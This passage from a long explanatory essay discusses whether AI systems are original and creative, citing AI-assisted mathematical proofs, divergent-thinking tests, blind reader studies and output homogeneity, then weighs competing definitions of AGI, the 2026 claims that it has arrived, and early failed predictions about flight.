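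Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and concedes that he isn't yet an expert in the parts it worked out. In a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a fast horse. In the same report, Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Conrad's former doctoral student Alessandro Masullo had spent almost 12 years on a rival proof without AI, and released his unfinished draft the same day. According to TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem*, readers have since used AI to help find possible problems in it.

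Alpöge and Claude therefore share the credit. Alpöge's choice of direction was probably essential, since earlier attempts with Claude had produced only by-products. But a person who suggests an approach and can't follow how it worked out didn't supply the whole idea. This is a stronger case for machine originality than one in which the mathematician could have finished the proof given enough time.

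On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster published a result on Navier–Stokes. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes it as stronger than OpenAI's. Part of the calculation the result depends on was still unpublished in the days after the announcement. OpenAI had also claimed to have solved part of another Millennium problem, on the foundations of particle physics, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists considered what to do with it. Until the proof is published, outsiders can't even tell whether it is correct.

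### Credit in the laboratory

Outside mathematics, it can be harder to separate a model's contribution from what people told it. Suppose a company announces that its model helped discover a new enzyme, a molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction in living things. A university laboratory then replies that it had studied the enzyme for years and had given the model its findings.

Both accounts could be true. The model could have helped with a discovery that was already well advanced, but a reader of the announcement might reasonably think it had done more. Laboratory tests can't settle this, because they show whether an enzyme works as claimed, not who thought of it. To know what the model added, we would have to compare the scientists' prompts with its answers and find out which parts of the answers the scientists hadn't already known or suspected.

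### Which kind of creativity is this?

Move 37, the cap set and the faster multiplication are examples of exploratory creativity in Boden's sense. The rules of Go and the definition of a line stayed the same, and the programs found something unusual that the rules had always allowed.

Most of the 2026 results are combinational. The unit-distance model brought in ideas from a distant field, Astra combined two papers on groups, and the quasi-Riemann proof made existing methods work together. Some critics see this as a weakness. Howlett, for example, attributes the result on groups to superhuman patience in assembling puzzle pieces rather than a profound leap. Patience is only part of the explanation, because published ideas can be combined in far too many ways to try them all, and experts who knew the pieces well hadn't put them together.

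Transformational creativity would change what mathematicians are able to think. The discovery of a mathematical object by Alpöge and an AI system is closer to exploration than to transformation. People had stopped looking for such an object after an influential 1996 paper asserted that it couldn't exist. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. The discovery corrected a mistake about what the existing rules allow, but it didn't change the rules.

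The Riemann proof is the best candidate. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize such problems because a solution should require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's description fits at least a new connection. The very long chains of theta lifts, whose length was Claude's idea, may turn out to be a new type of method, but nobody yet understands the proof well enough to say. If mathematicians start using such chains on other problems, and students learn them as an ordinary technique, the proof will have been transformational.

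## Are AI's writing, pictures and ideas original?

To assess originality, researchers test whether a model can come up with ideas that are far apart, ask readers to judge work without telling them who made it, look for overlap with existing text, and measure how varied a whole set of outputs is. Each of these methods captures only part of what Boden means by new, surprising and valuable, and no computer can check whether a poem is original the way Lean checks a proof. Researchers can adapt all of these methods to pictures, but the studies described here used text, so their figures don't apply to image generators.

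### Ten unrelated words

Psychologists have long measured divergent thinking, the ability to produce varied answers to an open question. In an older test, participants list unusual uses for a brick, and other people have to rate the answers. Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021) introduced a test that needs no raters, the Divergent Association Task, in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*. Participants name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible.

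A program represents each noun by a vector, a list of numbers calculated from the words that appear near it in a huge collection of text. Words that people use in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is close to 1 for such words and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, use this formula:

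score = 100 × (1 − average cosine over all pairs of words)

Suppose someone names only "cat", "dog" and "thimble", with invented cosines of 0.80 for cat and dog, 0.10 for cat and thimble, and 0.15 for dog and thimble. The average is 0.35, so the score is 65. If "justice" replaces "dog" and has cosines of 0.05 with "cat" and 0.03 with "thimble", the average falls to 0.06 and the score rises to 94. With ten words, there are 45 pairs to average.

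People who score well on the Divergent Association Task also tend to do well on other tests, such as finding uses for common objects. But the task's *About the task* page describes it as measuring "only a sliver" of creativity.

*Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) reported that GPT-4 outscored 96% of people. The largest comparison since then, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026), compared 100,000 people with models released up to June 2025. In that study, several leading models beat the average person, but none matched the average of the top half of people. GPT-4's best average score was 85.6, higher than the scores of 72% of people.

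The gap between 96% and 72% partly reflects which people the model is compared with. The average human score was 76.95 in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative than humans on divergent thinking tasks* and 80.86 among the 26,585 people in Zhuo and colleagues' data, so a score of 79 would be above average in the first sample but below average in the second.

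The comparison with the top half also puts the models at a disadvantage. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues chose those people by their scores on the same test, so the group includes some who wrote a lucky list, while each model's average includes its worst lists. A fairer comparison would test the same people again.

The models repeated words across their lists far more often than people did. GPT-4 used "microscope" in 70% of its lists and "elephant" in 60%, and a later version, GPT-4-turbo, used "ocean" in more than 90%. The most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of their lists. One person asked 500 times, with no memory of earlier answers, might repeat themselves too. The repetition still matters, even if each list is good, because millions of people use the same few models.

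High scores may also mean much less for a machine than for a person. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) found that no family of models scored higher than a program that drew ten nouns at random from a dictionary. The test is useful for people because their scores correlate with other abilities, which the random program lacks. Nakajima and colleagues therefore propose a version in which the words must differ from each other but all relate to a cue, such as "unity". Smaller models often did best on this version, while more advanced ones stayed closer to the cue and gave less varied words.

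### What blind readers prefer

Readers can judge the value of writing, which the distance between words doesn't measure. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Writers and models got the same instructions, which contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of what should happen.

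The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages to be imitated. Readers compared unlabeled pairs of passages, one by a human and one by AI, and chose the better written one or the one closer to the author's style. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

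| Readers | Question | Chose prompted AI | Chose fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Better written | about 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | about 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Better written | about 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | about 51% | 80% |

The paper gives odds ratios for the prompted models, and the percentages in that column follow from them. The odds ratios sound more dramatic than the percentages because an odds ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. The trained writers' 74%, for example, corresponds to an odds ratio of 8.16.

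Fine-tuning seems to have removed habits that trained readers dislike, such as clichés. A commercial detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, by Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), reports that experts preferred the fine-tuned AI in 62% of comparisons, but this appears to be the same experiment, not a replication.

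The result is strong evidence that a model can write a short passage as well as a trained writer, but weak evidence of originality, because the instructions specified the events and whose style to use. Even a perfect imitation of Rushdie adds nothing to how people write. The fine-tuned models also produced only 30 passages between them, although readers made 4,320 judgements of those passages.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a New York Times quiz taken by more than 86,000 readers, 54% of whom preferred the AI text. For the quiz, the AI system, Claude, chose an existing piece of strong writing and wrote its own version, so a person had again supplied the idea. A reader who took the quiz complains in the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) that some of the human passages Claude chose weren't especially good.

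### Checking for copied text

A passage that readers admire may be copied. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked that the fine-tuned models hadn't reproduced sentences from their training data. They also compared each output with the author's original passage using ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. "The river took the boat" and "the boat took the river" share "the … took the", three words out of five, so they score 0.6 although they mean opposite things. The fine-tuned models had low scores, between 0.16 and 0.23.

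Such a check has to be repeated for every model, since *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can make models reproduce copyrighted books they had memorised. It also can't detect a borrowed plot retold in new words. Pictures are even harder to check, because one picture can copy another's composition without any matching patches.

### Better stories, fewer ideas

Doshi and Hauser reported in 2024 that generative AI makes individual writers more creative but makes their stories less diverse as a collection. Suppose ten people write stories with ten different plots, and readers rate the stories 5 out of 10 on average. With a chatbot's help, the average rises to 6, but seven writers use the same suggested plot, so the ten stories have only four plots among them.

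Later studies looked at what models write by themselves. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot use and had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times. They measured similarity much as the word test does, but with vectors for whole texts. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. When asked for a motto about success and wealth, two models from Alibaba gave the same one, word for word.

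*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that unrelated requests are the wrong comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will be similar even if their ideas differ. Using data from Jiang's team, Schaeffer's team paired answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang's team had found 61% of pairs above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. So the sameness is real, but much smaller than the original comparison suggests.

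The best-known example changed somewhat when researchers repeated it. Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time and described the answers as forming two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues made the same request to 15 newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and weavers in 13.6%, alongside many rarer images. A single dominant idea hardly makes the models look more inventive, but the rarer images show that they can produce others. Across 12 topics, telling the model to be a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid what most models would write, reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 34% of the answers that expressed a clear idea. The number of different ideas didn't clearly rise.

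Neither team knows how often people would write about a river. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so the models may be reproducing our own lack of variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

*StoryScope* (2026) compared storytelling features in human and AI fiction, using 10,272 prompts, each with one story by a person and one by each of five models. The five models formed a tight cluster well apart from the human stories. Editing the stories for style didn't remove the difference.

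Models still have styles of their own. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Models can resemble each other and still be easy to tell apart, as painters of the same school can.

### Research ideas on paper and in practice

An idea for an experiment can impress readers and still fail when tested. In a large blind study, Si and colleagues had experts rate research ideas from other experts and from a language model. For each topic, the software generated 4,000 rough ideas with the help of published papers, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The experts rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human ones.

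*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) describes the follow-up, in which 43 researchers each carried out an idea assigned at random, from one source or the other. Reviewers then scored the finished projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the scores changed:

| Score | Machine ideas | Expert ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
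| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the projects were carried out, the machine ideas scored higher than the human ones on effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards they scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, but that difference could be due to chance. The follow-up therefore removed the machine ideas' lead but didn't establish that they were worse.

Selection may explain part of the drop. Software that picks the most impressive of 4,000 proposals will tend to pick some that look better than they are. An expert also chooses which idea to submit, but chooses from far fewer and knows from experience what goes wrong in practice. The fall in novelty is more surprising, since carrying out an idea doesn't change how original it is. The wording had probably made the ideas seem more original to the first reviewers than they were.

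### Why the results seem to conflict

*Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) notes that some experiments find people more creative than models and others find the reverse, probably because their methods differ. Some of the disagreement is about whether to compare averages or the best work. In *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025), leading models matched the average person at producing chains of associated words, but the best person scored 0.850 and the best model 0.825. The average matters for uses such as a birthday card verse, but the history of literature depends far more on the best work, and few of these tests involve anyone at that level.

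The writing that readers prefer can also be less original. Readers may like a river metaphor because it is familiar, and a model trained on their ratings will then use it more often. Its answers become more repetitive as a group, even if readers like each one. A study in which readers choose the better of two passages can't detect this repetition, however many readers take part.

Finally, readers may judge a work differently once they know who made it. In *Know Your Author* (2026), some readers were told that a story was by a person, some were told that it was by AI, and some were told nothing. Their average ratings were 4.72, 4.52 and 4.37, with no reliable difference. But the study had only about 250 readers, so it could easily have missed a half-point penalty for the AI label. Even a large penalty wouldn't show that blind readers were wrong about the prose, because some people value a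 story partly because somebody meant it, and a blind test deliberately excludes that consideration.

These results describe particular models used in particular ways. GPT-4o lost to trained writers when researchers only prompted it but narrowly beat them after fine-tuning, so the first result did not establish the limit of what the network could do. Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters and found that larger models score higher on the ten-word test, but that the gains shrink as models grow. This is evidence against expecting size alone to make models more inventive, but it doesn't show what a new training method would do. The test may also leave little room for higher scores, since random nouns already do so well on it.

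The machines' wins are no better as a basis for forecasts. Someone who writes 450 words from a summary doesn't have to decide what a book should be about or keep a reader interested for 300 pages. To test those skills, researchers would have to give people whole novels written without a supplied plot, then wait to see whether other novelists borrowed anything from them.

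## What capabilities would count as strong AI?

Strong AI usually means AI with general human-level capability, whether or not it has a mind. Searle's sense of the term requires a mind, so a machine could plan and write a good novel without being strong AI in that sense.

### The Chinese Room

The Chinese Room is Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle imagines himself alone in the room, matching symbols by their shapes. Chinese speakers can't tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. A computer running a program does the same kind of thing. Searle later set out the argument in steps:

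1. A program handles symbols only by their form.
2. Thoughts have meaning, because they are about something.
3. Handling symbols by their form isn't enough to give them meaning.
4. Therefore, running a program isn't enough to have a mind.

Searle uses the room to make the third step convincing. The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that his failure to understand Chinese doesn't matter because he is only one part of the system, just as a single brain cell doesn't understand English. If anything understands Chinese, it is Searle, the rulebook and the symbols together.

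Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and follow it in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. But what is true of a system needn't be true of whatever runs it. A laptop can simulate an old games console, and the simulated console can crash while the laptop keeps working. Similarly, the memorised program might support an understanding of Chinese that Searle doesn't share. This exposes a gap in his argument, though it gives no reason to think such an understanding exists.

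No list of capabilities could settle the question, because Searle assumes from the start that the room performs perfectly. If someone demands jokes or proofs, he can imagine a longer rulebook, and if they demand cameras and arms, he can reply that the cameras only send in more symbols. For the same reason, his argument doesn't predict that machines will fail at anything. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, leave the question aside because it gives engineers no test that a machine could fail. That is reasonable for anyone who wants to know what machines can do.

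### Passing for a person or doing a person's job

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Johnson reports in an article for the University of California that judges in a March 2025 experiment took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the actual humans for human. A machine that talked exactly like a person would have been judged human only as often as the actual humans were, so the judges were probably responding in part to their own idea of how people talk.

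The Turing test's main weakness is that it rewards imitating human flaws. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that programs in the Loebner Prize, a competition that used the test, had to imitate typing errors to fool the judges. He still likes that judges can ask anything, which prevents developers from tuning a model to a fixed set of questions.

Ng's own "Turing-AGI Test" also lets the judge choose the task, but replaces conversation with work. The judge designs a job lasting several days that can be done with a computer, a web browser and video calls. The machine might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback as it goes. It passes if it does as well as a skilled professional. Unlike the Turing test, this requires learning on the job. Success in one call centre would be weak evidence of general ability, but Ng doesn't say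 how many different jobs a machine would have to do, or report any results.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Such work could include cleaning and plumbing, but in practice people often apply the definition only to office jobs.

The coffee test, often credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. It has to find the machine, the coffee and a mug, and cope with whatever is in the way. Robots have done other chores in unfamiliar homes, so a pass seems within reach. But a robot could pass by practising coffee-making in thousands of kitchens, without being able to do much else. The test is therefore better at exposing systems that can't act in the physical world than at identifying general intelligence.

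### Measuring separate abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take ten domains from a psychological theory of human abilities:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
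- retrieving them
- vision
- hearing
- speed

Each domain contributes up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Storing long-term memories was a particularly serious weakness.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains that the total is an ordinary average, so strengths can make up for weaknesses. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in storing memories would get 90%, even though it would remember nothing from one day to the next. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give the same system 0%. We can't measure how much one missing ability matters, so neither figure is the correct one, and the separate scores are more useful than the total.

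In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) list ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. They propose giving the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system would get a separate score for each faculty, equal to the percentage of people it outperforms, rather than a single total.

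They suggest that a system above the median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. Most people wouldn't meet that standard. If the ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the true share must be higher, but it can't be more than half and is probably much less. The standard is reasonable for a machine meant to replace many different people, but not for one that only has to match an individual.

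Burnell and colleagues haven't scored any current system this way. Burnell and Kelly's separate announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (2026), lists learning among the five faculties where good tests are most lacking. Creativity isn't a faculty in the framework because its designers think the quality of creative work is too subjective and too dependent on the field to measure objectively. They would test related abilities instead, such as coming up with varied ideas.

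| Proposal | Learning after release | Physical skill | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Only within a conversation | Not tested | If the judge asks for it |
| Ng's test | Over several days | Not tested | If the job needs it |
| OpenAI's charter | As far as work needs it | Not excluded | As far as work needs it |
| Coffee test | Not required | Essential | Not required |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Partly, through memory | Not a domain | Not a domain |
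| Burnell and colleagues | Covered by learning and memory | Partly, through movement | Only related abilities |

A system could therefore count as AGI on several of these proposals without originating anything important.

### The claim that AGI is already here

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by four researchers from philosophy, linguistics and computer science. The comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), argues that language models already have general intelligence. The researchers start from the common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They don't require it to be perfect, master every subject, work like a brain or surpass people, because we don't require these things of one another.

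Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson summarises. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues say that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that few humans reach the third.

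The tiers rank tasks by how difficult people find them. Someone who wins an olympiad medal can nearly always learn a simple video game, so the medal is good evidence of broader ability. That inference is unreliable for a machine. In March 2026, the month after the comment appeared, the best model scored below 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Part of that failure was due to the harness, which discarded the models' reasoning between moves, but a person with a medal would almost certainly have scored higher.

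Chen and colleagues anticipate several objections, including that models need far more data than children. They answer this one by saying that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as an equally strong player who took one. The two are equally good at chess, but if general intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills efficiently, as Chollet thinks, the slower learner has less of it. The answer therefore assumes the view of intelligence that people like Chollet reject.

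The four argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose paralysis didn't reduce his intelligence. In the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Will Conner pointed out that Hawking had a body and goals of his own, so he isn't a good comparison for a system with neither. Daniel Story added that some human cognitive tasks involve controlling movement. If AGI must do almost everything people can do, its defenders can't call it human bias to include those tasks.

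Chen and colleagues also accept that models don't set their own goals, and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. The comparison works if general intelligence means being able to answer questions, but not if it requires noticing what needs doing without being told.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature* and published a longer version. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that the comment confuses test scores with the flexible, reliable competence that "AGI" originally meant. Their best evidence is a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people, but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. Models can therefore agree with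 people in most cases and still behave differently in the cases where care matters most.

Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite a forecast that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a report that few firms see meaningful returns. But firms can be slow to change how they work even when a technology is capable, and a forecast doesn't show what models can do. They also dismiss solutions to mathematical problems as recombinations of known techniques. The stronger proofs from later in 2026 need to be assessed separately, although many of those are combinational too.

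In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects that only people are black boxes. He argues that we know models work by predicting tokens, so we don't need to credit them with intelligence. But knowing what a network is trained to predict doesn't tell us how it predicts it, as the network that added modulo 113 showed. His argument also implies that if neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely, we would no longer need to credit people with intelligence. He could reply that human intelligence needs no proof because the concept comes from us, but then his distinction would depend on the concept's origin rather than on people being black boxes.

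The philosopher Tim Maudlin made the argument more carefully in the same discussion. He said that a large enough table of stored answers could carry on any typed conversation without being intelligent, so intelligence can't consist of behaviour. He argued that we are right to trust people's behaviour more as a sign of intelligence, because we know they produce it in roughly the way we do.

Such a table couldn't exist. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of 100 tokens, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A model small enough to run on real computers must do something other than look up complete answers. Maudlin accepts that the table is impossible and says his point is about the concept of intelligence. The point stands, but it leaves open whether what models do is similar enough to what we do to count as intelligence. *The Illusion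 of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the dispute to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of.

The philosophy blog post *Turing cycles* challenges the question itself, arguing that human-level intelligence is a set of interrelated abilities, so a machine may have it in one sense and lack it in another. This is the most helpful of the replies. Chen and colleagues make a good case that models have broad knowledge and skill, but calling this "general intelligence" adds no information about the abilities they lack.

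### Is any intelligence general?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the search for AGI rests on a mistake because there is no such thing as general intelligence. In December 2025, he called people's sense of their own generality an illusion. One of his examples is chess, which even grandmasters play poorly by a computer's standards because people can't hold enough positions in memory. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the argument that followed with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

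Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that no finite system can be good at everything, but said a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In this sense, it is roughly a Turing machine, the idealised computer that can run any program. He also found it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

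In a 2026 paper, Goldfeder, LeCun and their co-authors answered that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. We don't notice the problems we can't handle because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

Both arguments use a standard too far from ordinary life. Given enough time and memory, a cheap laptop could also run any program, so Hassabis's comparison doesn't distinguish a brain from a laptop. He needs the further claim that brains are good at learning new programs from experience. Nearly all the problems in LeCun's vast space are ones nobody will ever face, such as memorising a trillion random digits. People who ask whether a machine is general usually want to know whether it can learn the jobs, games and sciences that people can learn, in a reasonable time. Hassabis and LeCun could agree on the answer and still disagree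 about what the word "general" means.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system with this intelligence could adapt to outperform people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that they can't. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure it by how quickly the system learns a new skill. They don't expect one model to do this for everything, and argue that an AI system for folding proteins shouldn't also fold laundry.

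This proposal measures learning, whereas many definitions measure existing skill, but speed is an ambiguous measure. Suppose one system learns a job in an hour from a million examples, while another takes a month but needs only ten. The first learns faster, but the second is more efficient in Chollet's sense. Only the second would be useful for a rare disease with ten known patients. The proposal also depends on which tasks count as useful, which it does not specify. Many people would also call a system general if it could adapt to outperform people at any human task.

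### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues support their case with the no-free-lunch theorem, which the computer scientist David Wolpert proved for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, for search in 1997. Under the learning version, all learning methods do equally well on average on cases they haven't seen if every possible problem is equally likely.

Suppose a shop was open on Monday and Tuesday, and two learners predict Wednesday and Thursday. The first expects more of the same, so it predicts that the shop will be open on both days. The second expects the opposite and predicts that it will be closed. There are four possibilities:

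| Wednesday, Thursday | Days right, "same again" | Days right, "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Open, open | 2 | 0 |
| Open, closed | 1 | 1 |
| Closed, open | 1 | 1 |
| Closed, closed | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

This happens with any number of days and any method of prediction. Any prediction a learner makes for an unseen day is right in half of the possible cases. If all the cases are equally likely, Monday and Tuesday provide no information about Wednesday.

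Real shops keep regular hours. If "open, open" has a probability of 70% and the other three outcomes have 10% each, the first learner gets 1.6 days right on average and the second gets 0.4. A learner does well when its assumptions suit the problems it is given. The theorem doesn't limit how many kinds of problem one set of assumptions can suit.

The theorem therefore rules out a learner that is best at every conceivable problem, which Hassabis never claimed to have. It doesn't show that specialists beat generalists, because a specialist's average over all conceivable problems is no better than anyone else's. Goldfeder and colleagues also restate the theorem as a claim that a system must divide limited energy among its tasks. That is a separate argument that may be right for some tasks. But what a system learns from one task can also help with another, as videos of people at work helped robots,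 and only experiments can show which effect is larger.

### Moving the goalposts

Defenders of AI complain that whenever a machine passes a test, critics decide that the test never mattered. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives the example of chess, which people treated as a sign of thinking until the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess then lost much of its importance. When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, few newspapers cared. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine real intelligence in this way to keep it for themselves.

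Gary Marcus, one of the three critics in *Nature*, is often criticised himself. According to the LessWrong post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, in 2020 he published easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong and took them as a sign that the field needed different approaches. GPT-3 solved most of them. He then listed 15 problems that GPT-3 got wrong, and GPT-4 solved most of those. Developers may have trained the later models on the published problems, so these successes don't prove that the models understood them. They still count against Marcus's inference, because models of the same broad type solved most of the problems that he thought called for a different approach.

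Critics reply that the early tests were poor proxies. People need broader abilities to learn chess, but Deep Blue showed that a machine could play it without them. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, similarly argues that a machine that does well on the bar exam or another test designed for humans may be unable to do what a person with the same score could do.

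This reply is fair when critics can name an ability that the test was supposed to indicate and that the successful machine still lacks. Deep Blue, for example, couldn't hold a conversation or learn draughts. The reply is much less convincing when critics say only that the machine "isn't really thinking", or choose the next test after seeing which ones the machine fails. Critics can avoid suspicion by stating in advance what result would change their minds.

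Definitions of AGI have also become less demanding. Early ideas of machine intelligence included physical work, but robots struggled with objects, and Mitchell says that common definitions of AGI then lost their connection with the physical world. AGI came to mean the ability to do the mental tasks people can do, and later what someone can do at a computer with an internet connection. Ng complains that companies weaken the definition further when they want to say that AGI is only a few quarters away. Companies selling models and critics protecting their reputations have equal reason to choose a definition that suits them.

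### The claims after Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Reporters pressed him, and he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans*. He left readers to decide whether Astra qualified but said he thought it did. Three days later, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips OpenAI uses, said "AGI has arrived". Brockman then wrote that the AGI era was beginning, whether people dated it to this model, the last one or the next, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

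Marcus objected that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he accepted that Astra was a notable advance in areas such as programming, but not that it had shown general competence. He offered ten requirements of his own and said Astra met one or two. ARC Prize, which runs the puzzles that Astra did well on, also declined to call the model AGI.

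The consultancy Forrester disagreed in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, since he had helped write the 2025 definition with Hendrycks and then switched to a list that partly describes superintelligence. The criticism has some force, because failing a harder test doesn't show that Astra fails the easier one. Scoring Astra on the 2025 definition would be more informative, since the published 57% is for GPT-5, an earlier model. The result would depend partly on whether the testers counted written notes as long-term memory, because Astra's parameters don't change in use.

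OpenAI's own definition, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, gives Brockman limited support. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out workflows with many steps. These figures don't include human scores, so they can't show that Astra does worse than people or that it outperforms them at most jobs. Neither test includes manual work.

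OpenAI's launch materials make no formal claim of AGI. Such a claim would have legal consequences, because an October 2025 agreement with Microsoft requires an independent panel of experts to verify it. The panel would have to decide which jobs count as "most economically valuable work" and how much human help a system can have and still be "highly autonomous".

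## What do failed predictions about technology show?

Optimists about machines often point out that experts once dismissed flight and atomic energy. Sceptics can reply that enthusiasts promised fusion power and flying cars decades ago. Both kinds of prediction have failed, but some of the famous examples are less clear than people assume.

### Flying machines

In December 1896, the physicist Lord Kelvin declined an invitation to join Britain's Aeronautical Society, writing that he had not "the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". He gave no argument in the letter, so we can't tell where his reasoning went wrong. But there was already evidence against him. That May, the American Samuel Langley had flown an unmanned steam-powered model for about a kilometre. The blunter sentence attributed to Kelvin, "heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible", is much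 harder to trace to him.

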